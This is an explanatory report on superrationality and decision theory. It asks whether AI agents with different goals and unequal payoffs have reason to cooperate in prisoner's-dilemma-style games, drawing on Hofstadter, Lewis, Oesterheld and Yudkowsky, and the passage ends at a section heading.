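# Superrational cooperation between AI agents with different goals and unequal payoffs

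## Superrationality and the role of symmetry in its argument

Superrationality is a way of making decisions when each agent's outcome depends on what several agents do. A superrational agent assumes that others who reason as it does will reach the same conclusion, so it picks the act that would be best if everyone picked it. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter named the idea in a June 1983 *Scientific American* column, which he reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* traces the argument to earlier work by Davis in 1977 and Horgan in 1981.

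Copies of a single AI system are an obvious case for superrationality, since they reason alike almost by construction. Agents from different developers are a harder case because Hofstadter's argument assumes players in identical positions, and these agents may have different goals and unequal stakes.

### Payoffs, dominance and the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists describe a situation by listing the players, the acts open to each, and each player's payoff for every combination of acts. The payoffs are values of a utility function, which uses numbers to represent an agent's preferences over outcomes. The zero point and scale of these numbers are arbitrary, so adding ten to all of one player's payoffs, or doubling them, does not change the preferences they represent. A payoff of 6 for one player and 3 for another therefore does not show that the first is better off.

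In the prisoner's dilemma two players each choose, without knowing the other's choice, between cooperating (C) and defecting (D). These are the payoffs Hofstadter used, in dollars, with Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets $5 by defecting and $3 by cooperating. If Column defects, Row gets $1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defecting strictly dominates cooperating for Row, meaning that it pays more whatever Column does, and the same is true for Column. But if both defect, they get $1 each, when they could have had $3 each by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) sets out a general form in which only the order of the payoffs matters. A player gets the most from defecting alone, less from mutual cooperation,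 still less from mutual defection, and the least from cooperating alone.

The dilemma is one-shot if the players meet only once. They cannot repay a favour or punish a betrayal later, so the usual explanation of why selfish agents cooperate does not apply.

### The donation game

Oesterheld adapts Hofstadter's thought experiment into a game for twenty people. Each receives the same letter and answers C or D without contacting the rest. A player who answers C gives each of the other nineteen players $2, while a player who answers D gets $5. Every player cares only about their own bank balance.

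If *k* of the other nineteen cooperate, a cooperator receives 2*k* dollars and a defector receives 2*k* + 5.

| Outcome | Payoff to the player in question |
|---|---|
| The player defects, the other 19 cooperate | $43 |
| All 20 cooperate | $38 |
| All 20 defect | $5 |
| The player cooperates, the other 19 defect | $0 |

Defecting pays exactly $5 more at every value of *k*, so D dominates, as it does with two players. But if all twenty people defect, each gets $33 less than if all twenty cooperate.

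### Hofstadter's argument, step by step

Applied to the donation game, the argument runs as follows.

1. The players reason alike. Each decides by reasoning alone, and each knows this about the others.
2. They face the same problem, with the same acts, payoffs and information.
3. So they choose alike.
4. So only two outcomes are possible, all C and all D. In a payoff table these lie on the diagonal, the cells in which every player does the same thing.
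5. All C pays each player $38 and all D pays $5. Each player therefore has reason to cooperate.

Hofstadter supports the third step with an analogy to arithmetic. Two schoolchildren in different counties who divide 507 by 13 both get 39, without influencing each other. Everyone who follows a valid argument must likewise reach its conclusion, so if reasoning settles the dilemma at all, it gives every player the same answer.

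That version relies on the players being rational. Oesterheld distinguishes it from one in which the letter tells them only that they think in similar ways about odd problems like this one. He prefers the second version, partly because in practice no authority is available to certify that anyone is rational. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), points out that two partners may also be alike because they are prone to the same irrationality, which would support the third step just as well.

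Hofstadter requires the players to be more than similar. Each must also rely on the others to be rational, to rely on everyone else, and so on. He reserves the term "superrational" for reasoners who rely on one another in this way.

Players could also choose at random. In the donation game this doesn't help, because if all twenty cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 38*p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 + 33*p*, dollars, which is highest at *p* = 1. Randomizing does help in Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma", where twenty people may each send a telegram, and a billion dollars goes to the sender if exactly one arrives. If all send, or none does, nobody gets anything. The best shared policy is to send with probability 1/20, which gives each player a little under a 2 percent chance of the prize. Superrationality is therefore a rule for choosing a shared policy, and in the prisoner's dilemma that policy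 is to cooperate.

Hofstadter tried the dilemma on twenty friends, with *Scientific American* paying the winnings. Each friend made one choice, which was scored against each of the other nineteen choices using the two-player payoffs above. Universal cooperation would have paid $57 each and universal defection $19. Fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six who cooperated earned $15 each. Even some of the cooperators had not followed the argument. One flipped a coin, and another did not want to be recorded as a defector in an international journal. These results are only weak evidence against the argument, which covers only players who reason alike and know it. Hofstadter later wished that his letter had stressed the players' rationality. But the results do suggest that bright people who are told little more than that the others are bright too will not meet the first premise.

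### Where the argument needs symmetry

A game is symmetric if it stays the same when the players swap places. With two players, this means that both have the same acts and that whichever player plays *a* against *b* gets the same payoff.

With more players the definition needs some care. Let *u*(*i*, *s*) be the payoff to player *i* when the players' acts are *s*. Take any permutation π of the players, which moves player *i* into the seat of player π(*i*), and let each player's act move along. Write π(*s*) for the result, in which player π(*i*) does what player *i* did in *s*. The game is symmetric if all players have the same acts and

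*u*(*i*, *s*) = *u*(π(*i*), π(*s*))

for every player *i*, every combination of acts *s* and every permutation π.

Ham (2013), in *Notions of Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games*, calls such games fully symmetric and warns against a formula in a 1986 paper by Dasgupta and Maskin that rearranges the acts in the wrong direction. The error makes no difference with two players, but with three or more the formula holds only in games where all players get equal payoffs in every outcome. That would exclude the donation game, in which a lone defector gets $43 while the nineteen cooperators get $36 each. Under the correct definition, the donation game is symmetric because the same rule (2*k* for a cooperator, 2*k* + 5 for a defector) determines every player's payoff.

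The definition also assumes that we already know which acts of different players count as "the same". Ham points out that relabelling the acts of a symmetric game can make it fail the formula, even though the game is strategically unchanged.

Hofstadter's argument uses symmetry twice, first to infer that players who reason the same way will act the same way. A decision procedure takes an agent's goals and situation as input and gives a choice as output. Two runs of the same procedure must give the same choice if their inputs are the same. In a symmetric game they are, since each player's description of the problem reads the same once "I" and "the others" replace the names. Fourny (2017), in *Common Counterfactual Belief of Rationality Subsumes Superrationality on Symmetric Games*, accordingly treats symmetry as a requirement for the players' reasonings to be identical. When the inputs differ,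 the same procedure can produce different choices, just as long division gives 39 for 507 divided by 13 and 169 for 507 divided by 3.

The other use comes in the last step, which passes from the same act to the same payoff. Suppose everyone plays *a*. Swapping players *i* and *j* then leaves the combination of acts exactly as it was, so the formula makes their payoffs equal. Tohmé and Viglizzo (2018), in *Superrational types*, prove this as a lemma. It follows that whichever diagonal outcome is best for one player is best for all of them, and that a symmetric game with finitely many acts always has at least one such outcome. Without symmetry there may be none. Their example is the Battle of the Sexes, where two people want to spend the evening together but one prefers boxing and the other ballet:

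| | Boxing | Ballet |
|---|---|---|
| **Boxing** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Ballet** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both players could be certain of making the same choice and still not know which to make, because "pick whatever is best if we both pick it" gives boxing for Row and ballet for Column. Letting them randomise with a shared probability does not help, because Row would want both to choose boxing with certainty and Column would want the same for ballet.

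A small change to the donation game separates the two uses of symmetry. If just one player receives $30 instead of $5 for defecting, that player still prefers all C ($38) to all D ($30), as everyone else does, so the last step still works. The earlier step is in doubt, because this player now faces a different problem, and the same procedure might tell the other nineteen to cooperate and this one to defect. If the $30 is raised to $50, the last step fails too, because this player would prefer all D. The last step therefore doesn't require full symmetry, only that the players agree on which diagonal outcome is best. Several proposals for asymmetric games start from cases where they disagree.

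### The causal objection and the evidential reply

Decision theorists disagree about whether this argument gives a player a reason to cooperate. Both main camps rank acts by expected utility, the probability-weighted average of the utilities of the possible outcomes, but they differ over which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of each outcome given that the player performs the act, while causal decision theorists consider only what the act causes.

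In the earlier two-player table, suppose Row is 90 percent sure that Column will make the same choice as Row, whether Row cooperates or defects. Under evidential decision theory, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4. A causal decision theorist replies that Row's choice has no effect on Column's, so both calculations should use the same probability *q* that Column cooperates. Cooperating is then worth 3*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*) = 1 + 4*q*, which is larger for every *q*.

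Lewis takes the causal side. He thinks defecting is rational no matter how alike the two partners are or how certain they are of deciding alike, because neither partner's choice affects the other's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* calls cooperating with a psychological twin "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is evidence that the twin will cooperate but does not cause the twin to do so.

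Lewis also showed that the same disagreement had already arisen over Newcomb's problem. In that problem, a player may take either an opaque box alone or both it and a transparent box that holds $1,000. The opaque box contains a million dollars only if a reliable predictor foresaw that the player would leave the thousand. If the other prisoner takes the predictor's role, so that each player's million depends on the other declining a thousand, the result is a prisoner's dilemma. The players do not have to be very alike for the two theories to disagree. Lewis calculates that, at those stakes and with value proportional to money, they disagree once the agent's average confidence that the players' choices will match exceeds 0.5005.

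The evidential reply is most persuasive with exact copies. Oesterheld asks the reader to imagine that the other nineteen players are atom-for-atom duplicates who decide deterministically in the same surroundings. It is then impossible for one player to defect while the rest cooperate. No player can get the $43 for defecting alone, so the choice is between $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects. The less alike the players are, the weaker the evidence each one's choice gives about the others. Knowledge of the others' choices also weakens it. A player who learns from a reliable source that eighteen of the nineteen will defect can no longer treat their own choice as evidence of what those eighteen will do.

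Cooperators do better among their own kind, but causal theorists regard such cases as rewarding irrationality. Many can add that it would be rational to turn oneself into a cooperator beforehand. Oesterheld agrees that a causal theorist who knew they would be copied tonight should commit today to cooperating with the copies. But this gives them a reason to cooperate only with copies made after the commitment, not with agents who were already similar to them. Philosophers remain split, with about 30 percent of professional philosophers favouring taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem and about 20 percent favouring taking one, according to a survey published in 2014 that Oesterheld cites.

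The rest of this report assumes that the evidential reply is correct. Under that assumption, a player in the donation game has good reason to cooperate with nineteen others who match them in every respect relevant to the choice. It is unclear how much of that reason remains when the players want different things, or when some have far more to lose than others.

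## Different goals and asymmetric payoffs are separate conditions

The players in the donation game have different goals, because each cares about a different bank account, even though each would describe the goal as "my own balance". Oesterheld relies on this difference when he extends the argument to agents with different values. The game is still symmetric, because symmetry is a property of the pattern of payoffs, and two agents with no goal in common can face the same pattern. Payoff patterns can also differ between agents who both want money, as happened when one player was offered $30 for defecting and the rest $5.

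### Humans and a paperclip maximiser

In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky built a dilemma between agents with nothing in common. He objects to the usual story, in which two prisoners are supposed to care only about their own sentences. He argues that people cannot become selfish on instruction, and that most would feel something for an accomplice facing three years in prison, so years or dollars do not measure what they want.

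One reader of the post calculated how much this matters when each player gives the other's money half as much weight as their own. For the players' utilities to match Hofstadter's table (5, 3, 1 and 0), a lone defector would have to win $10 and a lone cooperator would have to lose $5.

Yudkowsky therefore replaces the confederate with a paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical agent from another universe whose only goal is to have more paperclips there. Four billion people have a fatal disease that only "substance S" can cure, and the maximiser can make paperclips from the same substance. Each side gets one chance to seize extra S, but doing so destroys part of the supply. The two sides have never dealt with each other before and never will again.

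| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

In Yudkowsky's example, humans want to save lives, the other player wants paperclips, and neither gives any weight to what the other wants. Each gets 3 units for defecting alone, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating alone. The game is symmetric if each side's utility rises in proportion to the quantity it gets. Yudkowsky picked the figures to provoke indignation at giving up a billion lives for two paperclips, and he grants that cooperating here does not seem fair. But both sides prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, as in any prisoner's dilemma. He replied "I didn't say I would defect" to a reader who took the moral to be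 that humans should defect.

The symmetry depends on the assumption that utility is proportional to the number of lives or paperclips. Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, makes a similar assumption in its version of the dilemma, where each prisoner's utility is strictly linear in years of prison avoided. The assumption is less safe for human lives. If saving the first billion people mattered more to humanity than saving the third, the utilities of saving 0, 1, 2 and 3 billion might be 0, 1, 1.4 and 1.7. The game would then be asymmetric, although the table of lives and paperclips would be the same.

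### Why "my stakes are larger than yours" needs a further comparison

Neither side's utility function can show that the humans in this story have far more at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains why with an example about holidays. Suppose you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, and you are indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must have 3/4. If Amsterdam has 1 and Cardiff 5, Bangkok must have 4. Both scales represent the same preferences, as do any two scales *u* and *u*′ where *u*′ = *au* + *b* and *a* is positive (here *a* is 4 and *b* is 1).

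Even if I share all of these preferences, including the one about the lottery, Cardiff might matter more to one of us than to the other. The three cities might range from terrible to wonderful for one of us, and only from quite bad to bad for the other.

A claim that one agent has more at stake than another has no meaning without a way to compare their utilities. A currency that both agents value could provide one, as could a moral judgement about how much each agent's preferences should count. The human judgement that a life matters more than a paperclip does not put the two utility functions on a common scale, because it is already part of the human one. Neither the human function nor the paperclip maximiser's gives any weight to what the other agent values.

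The relative sizes of the gaps between one agent's preferences don't depend on the choice of scale. Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on both scales above and on any other permissible scale. Stakes can therefore be unequal in a sense that needs no common scale, because one agent can stand to lose more from exploitation, relative to its own gain from mutual cooperation, than another does.

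### An exact test for the prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists label a player's four payoffs *T* (temptation, for defecting alone), *R* (reward, for mutual cooperation), *P* (punishment, for mutual defection) and *S* (the "sucker's" payoff, for cooperating alone). The order *T* > *R* > *P* > *S* defines a prisoner's dilemma.

Because the zero point and unit are free, we can choose them so that mutual defection is worth 0 to each player and mutual cooperation is worth 1. To do this we subtract *P* from each of the player's payoffs and divide by *R* − *P*. Two numbers then describe everything else about the player's position:

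- the temptation ratio, (*T* − *P*)/(*R* − *P*), which is what the player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of ending in mutual defection
- the exploitation ratio, (*P* − *S*)/(*R* − *P*), which is what the player loses by being the one exploited

Both use the player's own gain from mutual cooperation as the unit.

A two-player prisoner's dilemma is symmetric after rescaling if and only if both ratios are the same for the two players. When the ratios match, the rescaled payoffs are identical, so swapping the players changes nothing. Rescaling cannot make unequal ratios equal, because adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs cancels out within each difference, and multiplying them by a positive number cancels out between each ratio's numerator and denominator. Pairing one player's cooperation with the other's defection cannot make the game symmetric either, because any swap that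 preserves the game must match one player's dominant action with the other's.

*Scaling the phase-planes of social dilemma strengths shows game-class changes* (Ito and Tanimoto, 2018) uses almost the same pair of numbers to study how cooperation evolves. Its first number, (*T* − *R*)/(*R* − *P*), is the temptation ratio minus 1, and its second is the exploitation ratio. The paper uses the first to measure how strongly players are drawn to exploit others, and the second to measure how strongly they are driven to avoid being exploited. The games it studies are symmetric, so one pair describes every player, but an asymmetric game needs a pair for each player.

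Here are Hofstadter's payoffs for Row alongside two possible opponents.

| | *T* | *R* | *P* | *S* | Temptation ratio | Exploitation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Column, version A | 480 | 280 | 80 | −20 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Column, version B | 10 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

Row's game with version A passes the test because each of Column's payoffs is 100 times Row's, minus 20. It passes despite looking badly skewed, since Column can win 480 or lose 20, while Row never wins more than 5 and never loses anything. Version B fails, although it shares three of its four payoffs with Row and looks much more even. The humans with diminishing concern for lives also fail, with ratios of 1.75 and 2.5 compared with the maximiser's 2 and 1.

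### From different content to different acts

In the mildest case, two agents differ only in what they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the prisoner's dilemma gives an example. Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and both would like two caps even more. Each must decide whether to keep their cap or give it to the other person. If each values their own cap at *V* and the other cap at *kV* (with *k* greater than 1), the payoffs are *T* = *V* + *kV*, *R* = *kV*, *P* = *V* and *S* = 0. The ratios are *k*/(*k* − 1) and 1/(*k* − 1).

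*V* has dropped out, so it makes no difference if Rose's numbers are all a thousand times Bill's. As long as *k* is the same for both, the game is symmetric, even though one of them wants red and the other blue. The payoffs don't determine whether two agents' decision procedures respond only to this shared structure and ignore whether the choice is about caps or lives.

#### The same ranking with different ratios

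Suppose instead that Bill has *k* = 1.5 and Rose has *k* = 3. Bill's ratios are 3 and 2, while Rose's are 1.5 and 0.5. Bill gains little from the exchange compared with what he would lose by giving his cap away for nothing. This is still a prisoner's dilemma because both players rank the four outcomes in the same order as before. The encyclopedia's definition for asymmetric games applies to each player separately and doesn't depend on how one player's payoffs compare with the other's.

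Ham's *Notions of Anonymity, Fairness and Symmetry for Finite Strategic-Form Games* (2013) describes the general distinction, which goes back to John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten. Two games are ordinally the same if the players have the same preferences over definite combinations of acts. They are cardinally the same if the preferences also agree when players randomise. Any transformation that keeps the payoffs in the same order preserves ordinal sameness, but only the rescalings above preserve cardinal sameness. Bill's position matches Rose's ordinally but not cardinally.

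If both players are certain they will do the same thing, the ordinal match is enough, because both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The ratios matter when the players are unsure of each other or can randomise.

When players can randomise, the size of the payoffs can determine whether mutual cooperation is the best joint plan. The encyclopedia calls a prisoner's dilemma "pure" if no pair of independent random choices would give both players more, on average, than mutual cooperation. This is true when the product of the two players' values of *T* − *R* is no larger than the product of their values of *R* − *S*. When both players have Hofstadter's payoffs, the products are 4 and 9, so the dilemma is pure. When Row meets version B of Column, they are 14 and 9, so it is impure. For example, if Row cooperates with probability 0.9 and Column with probability 0.95, Row expects 3.045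 and Column 3.02, both slightly more than the 3 they would each get from mutual cooperation.

Few real pairs of agents will have exactly equal ratios, so it matters whether a small difference is as bad as a large one. *Computing Game Symmetries and Equilibria That Respect Them* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines symmetry by exact equality of payoffs and leaves a general theory of approximate symmetry to future work. It does discuss one suggestive case, in which two strangers each pick a colour. They get 12 points each if both pick yellow, both pick blue or both pick green, 10 each if both pick red, and nothing if they pick different colours. Since nothing distinguishes yellow, blue and green, players who aim for 12 will match only a third of the time and average 4 points, so they do better by both picking red.

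Now suppose the three high prizes are 11.9, 12 and 12.1. The game is no longer strictly symmetric, because one colour is best. But the economist Eric van Damme argued in 1997 that even the slightest uncertainty about the payoffs may be reason enough for both players to pick red. This game is about telling acts apart rather than players, so it only indirectly supports the idea that reasoning from symmetry still works when agents differ slightly.

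#### Different rankings

A more serious asymmetry arises when the players rank the outcomes differently. In the following game Alice's payoff comes first.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 18 | 0, 12 |
| **Alice defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

Defecting dominates for Alice, who gets 12 instead of 2 if Bob cooperates and 4 instead of 0 if he defects. She also prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Bob's payoffs are ordered as in a stag hunt. He likes mutual cooperation best, and he would want to match Alice's choice whether she cooperated or defected. Rescaling can't turn her payoffs into his, because Alice and Bob rank the outcomes differently and rescaling preserves rankings.

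This is not strictly a prisoner's dilemma, because mutual defection is not worse for both players than mutual cooperation. No other cell of the table is better for both than mutual defection, although each player can average more than 4 if both randomise independently. As in the Battle of the Sexes, perfect correlation does not help, because Alice would want both to defect and Bob would want both to cooperate.

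Mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff, 20, while no other outcome totals more than 12. This doesn't establish that it is better overall, because the totals depend on the scales. Multiplying Alice's payoffs by 10 leaves her preferences unchanged, but mutual cooperation then totals 38, mutual defection 44, and Alice defecting alone 120. Any proposal for what the two should do, whether it uses side payments or a rule for weighing their interests, has to add something that the argument for symmetric games does not need.

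#### Different acts

The players may not have the same acts, though sometimes this is only a matter of labels. In Matching Pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. Swapping the players changes who wins, so the game fails the strict definition of symmetry, which Tewolde and colleagues call total symmetry. It meets a broader definition that they take from John Nash, which also allows swapping heads and tails for one of the players.

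Relabelling cannot help if one player has more acts than the other. The encyclopedia describes an "optional" prisoner's dilemma in which each player may also decline to play, for a payoff between *P* and *R*. Suppose only Column has this third act. Defecting no longer dominates for Column, who would rather stay out than defect against a defector. Column's three acts also cannot be matched one-to-one with Row's two, so "both players do the same thing" has no meaning when Column stays out. The diagonal of the payoff table, on which Hofstadter's argument relies, therefore no longer covers all of Column's choices.

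### Goals that leave nothing to gain

Even with perfect correlation, cooperation is pointless unless it can leave the agents better off. Oesterheld lists the conditions for this when agents are too far apart ever to interact. Each agent must care about states of the world, not only about its own acts or states of mind, and must care about what happens in places where the others can act. The others must be able to work out what it wants and have the means to provide it. Everyone must also do better if all follow the cooperative policy than if none do.

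Working out what another agent wants may be the hardest of these in practice. Oesterheld discusses Yudkowsky's view that human values are fragile, so an agent that misunderstands them slightly could produce a future with almost no value. Yudkowsky's example is a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks our dislike of boredom, and so replays one perfect experience forever. Oesterheld replies that this future would still be much better than one full of suffering. If he is right, an agent with only a rough idea of another agent's goals can still help that agent a good deal.

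Three kinds of goals rule out gains from compromise however well the agents understand each other.

**Identical goals.** If two agents agree on the value of every outcome, neither can gain at the other's expense, so no dilemma arises. The reader who worked out the payoffs for half-selfish players found this limit. When both players give equal weight to each other's money and their own, every outcome gives them the same utility, so the table cannot be a prisoner's dilemma. Such agents may still have to coordinate, like the strangers choosing colours, but they have nothing to trade. Copies of an AI system are in this position only if they care about the same outcomes. If each copy wants a high balance in its own account, their goals differ in the relevant sense, however similar the copies are.

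**Directly opposed goals.** Oesterheld imagines a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples. They rule separate universes, use the same decision algorithm and have a hundred tons of steel each. If each makes only the product they want, the queen gets a hundred tons' worth of paperclips. If each makes what the other wants, the king makes her the same amount. The payoff from mutual cooperation, *R*, therefore equals the payoff from mutual defection, *P*, so cooperation gains them nothing and the two ratios that divide by that gain are undefined. In a variant where production becomes more efficient as volume grows, both monarchs do worse if they split their steel between the two products than if they specialise.

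Oesterheld expects pure opposition to be rare, because most resources suit one goal better than another. It disappears from his example if each monarch's steel yields twice as much of the other's product as of their own. The queen then gets 300 if she keeps her steel for paperclips while the king works for her, 200 if both work for each other, 100 if neither does, and 0 if she works for the king while he keeps his steel for himself. The king's payoffs follow the same pattern, and the ratios are 2 and 1, the same as for the humans and the paperclip maximiser. The monarchs have the same goals as before, but they now face a symmetric prisoner's dilemma and have a reason to cooperate.

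Some agents have goals that the other party can do little or nothing to advance. Oesterheld's "Namuhs" are a distant species, skilled in decision theory, who care only about other Namuhs. Their bodies could not exist under our laws of physics, and they do not count simulated Namuhs. Since humans can neither help nor harm them, a Namuh's payoff depends only on its own act. Helping humans would lower that payoff, so it prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation. Oesterheld also describes a civilisation of mathematicians who value only new and interesting mathematics. Humans could in principle help them, but the mathematicians are so skilled that they would probably find anything we could offer on their own.

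The paperclip maximiser is as indifferent to human lives as the Namuhs are to us. It can still gain from cooperation, because the humans' choice affects how much of substance S is left for paperclips.

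## Whether the same reasoning applied to different goals gives correlated choices

The humans and the paperclip maximiser both gain from mutual cooperation, but this gives the humans a reason to cooperate only if their cooperating makes it more probable that the maximiser cooperates too. In a symmetric game, players who reason alike apply the same procedure to the same input, so they must make the same choice. Agents with different goals apply the procedure to different inputs, so any correlation between their choices must have another source.

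### One procedure with two inputs

Suppose that agents A and B use the same decision procedure but have different goals. (The next section discusses whether goals and procedures can vary independently.) Someone who knows exactly what the procedure does with each agent's goals learns nothing about B by watching A. A's choice is evidence about B's only when the procedure is partly unknown.

If a pocket calculator that may be faulty correctly gives 39 for 507 divided by 13, we become more confident that it will give 169 for 507 divided by 3. The answers differ and neither causes the other, but both depend on whether the calculator works. Similarly, A's choice is evidence about the procedure A and B both use, and so about B's choice.

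Oesterheld notes that this kind of correlation makes sense only if probabilities are degrees of belief. If we watched two similar agents make the same decision repeatedly, their choices would be uncorrelated in the data, because neither agent's choice would ever vary. The correlation is in the beliefs of someone who does not yet know what the agents will choose.

He adds that when you act for some reason, you learn nothing about agents who don't know or care about that reason. If the humans cooperated out of a fondness for paperclips, they would learn nothing about whether the maximiser will spare human lives. A donation game player named Dennis also can't gain by adopting the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He likes the rule because it favours him, and every other player has the same kind of reason to make an exception of themselves.

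Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, put this idea in a general form. Their agents predict their own acts as well as everyone else's. In a repeated game, each hypothesis an agent considers gives a policy for every player, and within any one hypothesis the players choose independently in each round. To evaluate an act, the agent updates its beliefs as if it had seen itself perform that act, and then predicts the others:

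P(B's act | A's act) = Σ P(*h* | A's act) × P(B's act | *h*), summed over the hypotheses *h*.

A's act changes only the weights on the hypotheses, so the dependence is informational, not causal. It disappears if the agent's beliefs about its own policy are independent of its beliefs about the others' policies. Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons these beliefs might not be independent. Agents may share an origin, as AI systems built on the same base model do, or they may have separately reached similar solutions to similar problems. The paper's examples of cooperation use identical agents in symmetric games, so they don't show what happens when the goals differ.

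### A worked example

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers, A and B have different goals and face a prisoner's dilemma. They know that they share a decision procedure, which is equally likely to be S or N. S (not the sucker's payoff here) weighs the correlation between the players' choices, while N follows dominance. Both procedures are a little unpredictable, and B's goals make cooperation somewhat less attractive under S.

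| | Probability that A cooperates | Probability that B cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| **Procedure S** | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| **Procedure N** | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Before choosing, A expects to cooperate with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. By Bayes' rule, the probability of S is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9 if A cooperates and 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 if A defects. A can then predict B:

- If A cooperates, B cooperates with probability 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64.
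- If A defects, B cooperates with probability 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.16.

The difference, 0.48, is A's evidential influence on B. Finnveden's *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?* writes this as *d*<sub>A</sub>(B|A), where the subscript shows that A assigns both probabilities.

The influence is a product of two factors. A's choice moves the probability of S by 0.8, and a change from N to S moves B's probability of cooperating by 0.6, which gives 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Here are the same calculation from B's side and two variants:

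| | Other cooperates, if I cooperate | Other cooperates, if I defect | Evidential influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's influence on B | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.48 |
| B's influence on A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| A's influence on B if both had A's goals | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| A's influence on B if B cooperates with probability 0.1 under S too | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

In this example, the difference in goals reduces A's influence by a quarter, from 0.64 to 0.48. In the last row, it removes all of A's influence. A's cooperation is still strong evidence that both agents use S, but B has no more reason to cooperate under S than under N. Oesterheld's Namuhs, whom humans can neither help nor harm, would be in B's position in that row. Agents can therefore be certain that they reason alike and still have no influence on each other.

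To measure how closely two policies are linked, Meulemans and colleagues divide their joint probability by the product of their separate probabilities and take the logarithm. In the original example this gives log₂(0.5/(0.5 × 0.5)), or 1 bit. The result is also 1 bit for two agents with A's goals, although A's influence is larger in that case. In the last row it is 0 bits. The measure shows how much one policy reveals about the other, not how often the two agents act alike.

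A and B have slightly different influence on each other even though they agree on all the probabilities. If we count cooperation as 1 and defection as 0, the covariance between their choices is 0.12. Each agent's influence is that covariance divided by the variance of its own choice. The variance is 0.25 for A and 0.24 for B, so A's influence is 0.48 and B's is 0.5.

Larger differences arise when the agents have different information. Finnveden imagines Alice, Bob and Carol in a circle, where each can pay $1 to send $10 to the person on their right. Before deciding, each learns whether that person paid, except that one of them gets a random answer so the process can start. Each then has little influence on the neighbour to the right, whose choice they probably already know, but may have considerable influence on the neighbour to the left. Only the left-hand neighbour can send them money,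 so they can still have a reason to pay.

### When an agent knows its own procedure

A's influence on B depends on A's uncertainty about whether it runs S. Suppose A inspects its own code and becomes 99 percent sure that it does. A would then attribute a defection mostly to the one-in-ten chance of defecting under S, so its influence on B would drop from 0.48 to about 0.05. If A were certain, its influence would be zero.

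Evidential decision theorists rely on the same effect to avoid an implausible conclusion in another problem. Oesterheld discusses a case in which a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 percent among carriers and from 11 to 8 percent among everyone else. But most chewers carry the gene, so chewing is evidence of having it, and evidential decision theory seems to recommend against chewing. One answer is that if you decide by applying a decision theory to these figures, your reasoning already explains your choice. Your choice is then little or no evidence about your genes, just as a wet lawn is little or no evidence of rain when you know that the sprinkler was on.

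However, an agent that knows it runs S can explain its own cooperation in the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) point out in *Functional Decision Theory* that a version of evidential decision theory based on this kind of defence gives the sensible answer in a similar problem about smoking, but also recommends taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

The best reply is that you can know your procedure without knowing what it will conclude. A programmer may know every line of a chess program and still be unable to predict its next move. Similarly, A may know that it and B both run S without knowing whether S will end up favouring cooperation. The worked example still applies if its two rows stand for two possible conclusions of the shared reasoning instead of two procedures. A's influence then lasts as long as A is still deliberating. Finnveden makes a related point about B's influence on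 A, which is zero once we take A's choice as given, because that choice can no longer vary.

An agent may also be certain of its choice before it has finished deliberating. If A gives defection a probability of zero, the probability that B cooperates given that A defects is undefined. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an evidential agent who is certain she will take one box in Newcomb's problem. She cannot evaluate taking two, so she takes one. If she had been certain of taking two, she would have taken two for the same reason.

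Meulemans and colleagues let an agent that is certain of its act evaluate the alternative by giving the alternative a small probability, ε, and letting ε shrink to zero. Suppose A believes that both agents will cooperate with probability 1 − ε and that both will defect with probability ε. However small ε is, B defects if A does, so A should cooperate. But A could instead assign probability ε to defecting while B cooperates. In the limit, A is again certain of mutual cooperation, but it now expects B to cooperate even if A defects, so A should defect. The result therefore depends on A's initial beliefs about its similarity to B.

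#### Functional decision theory

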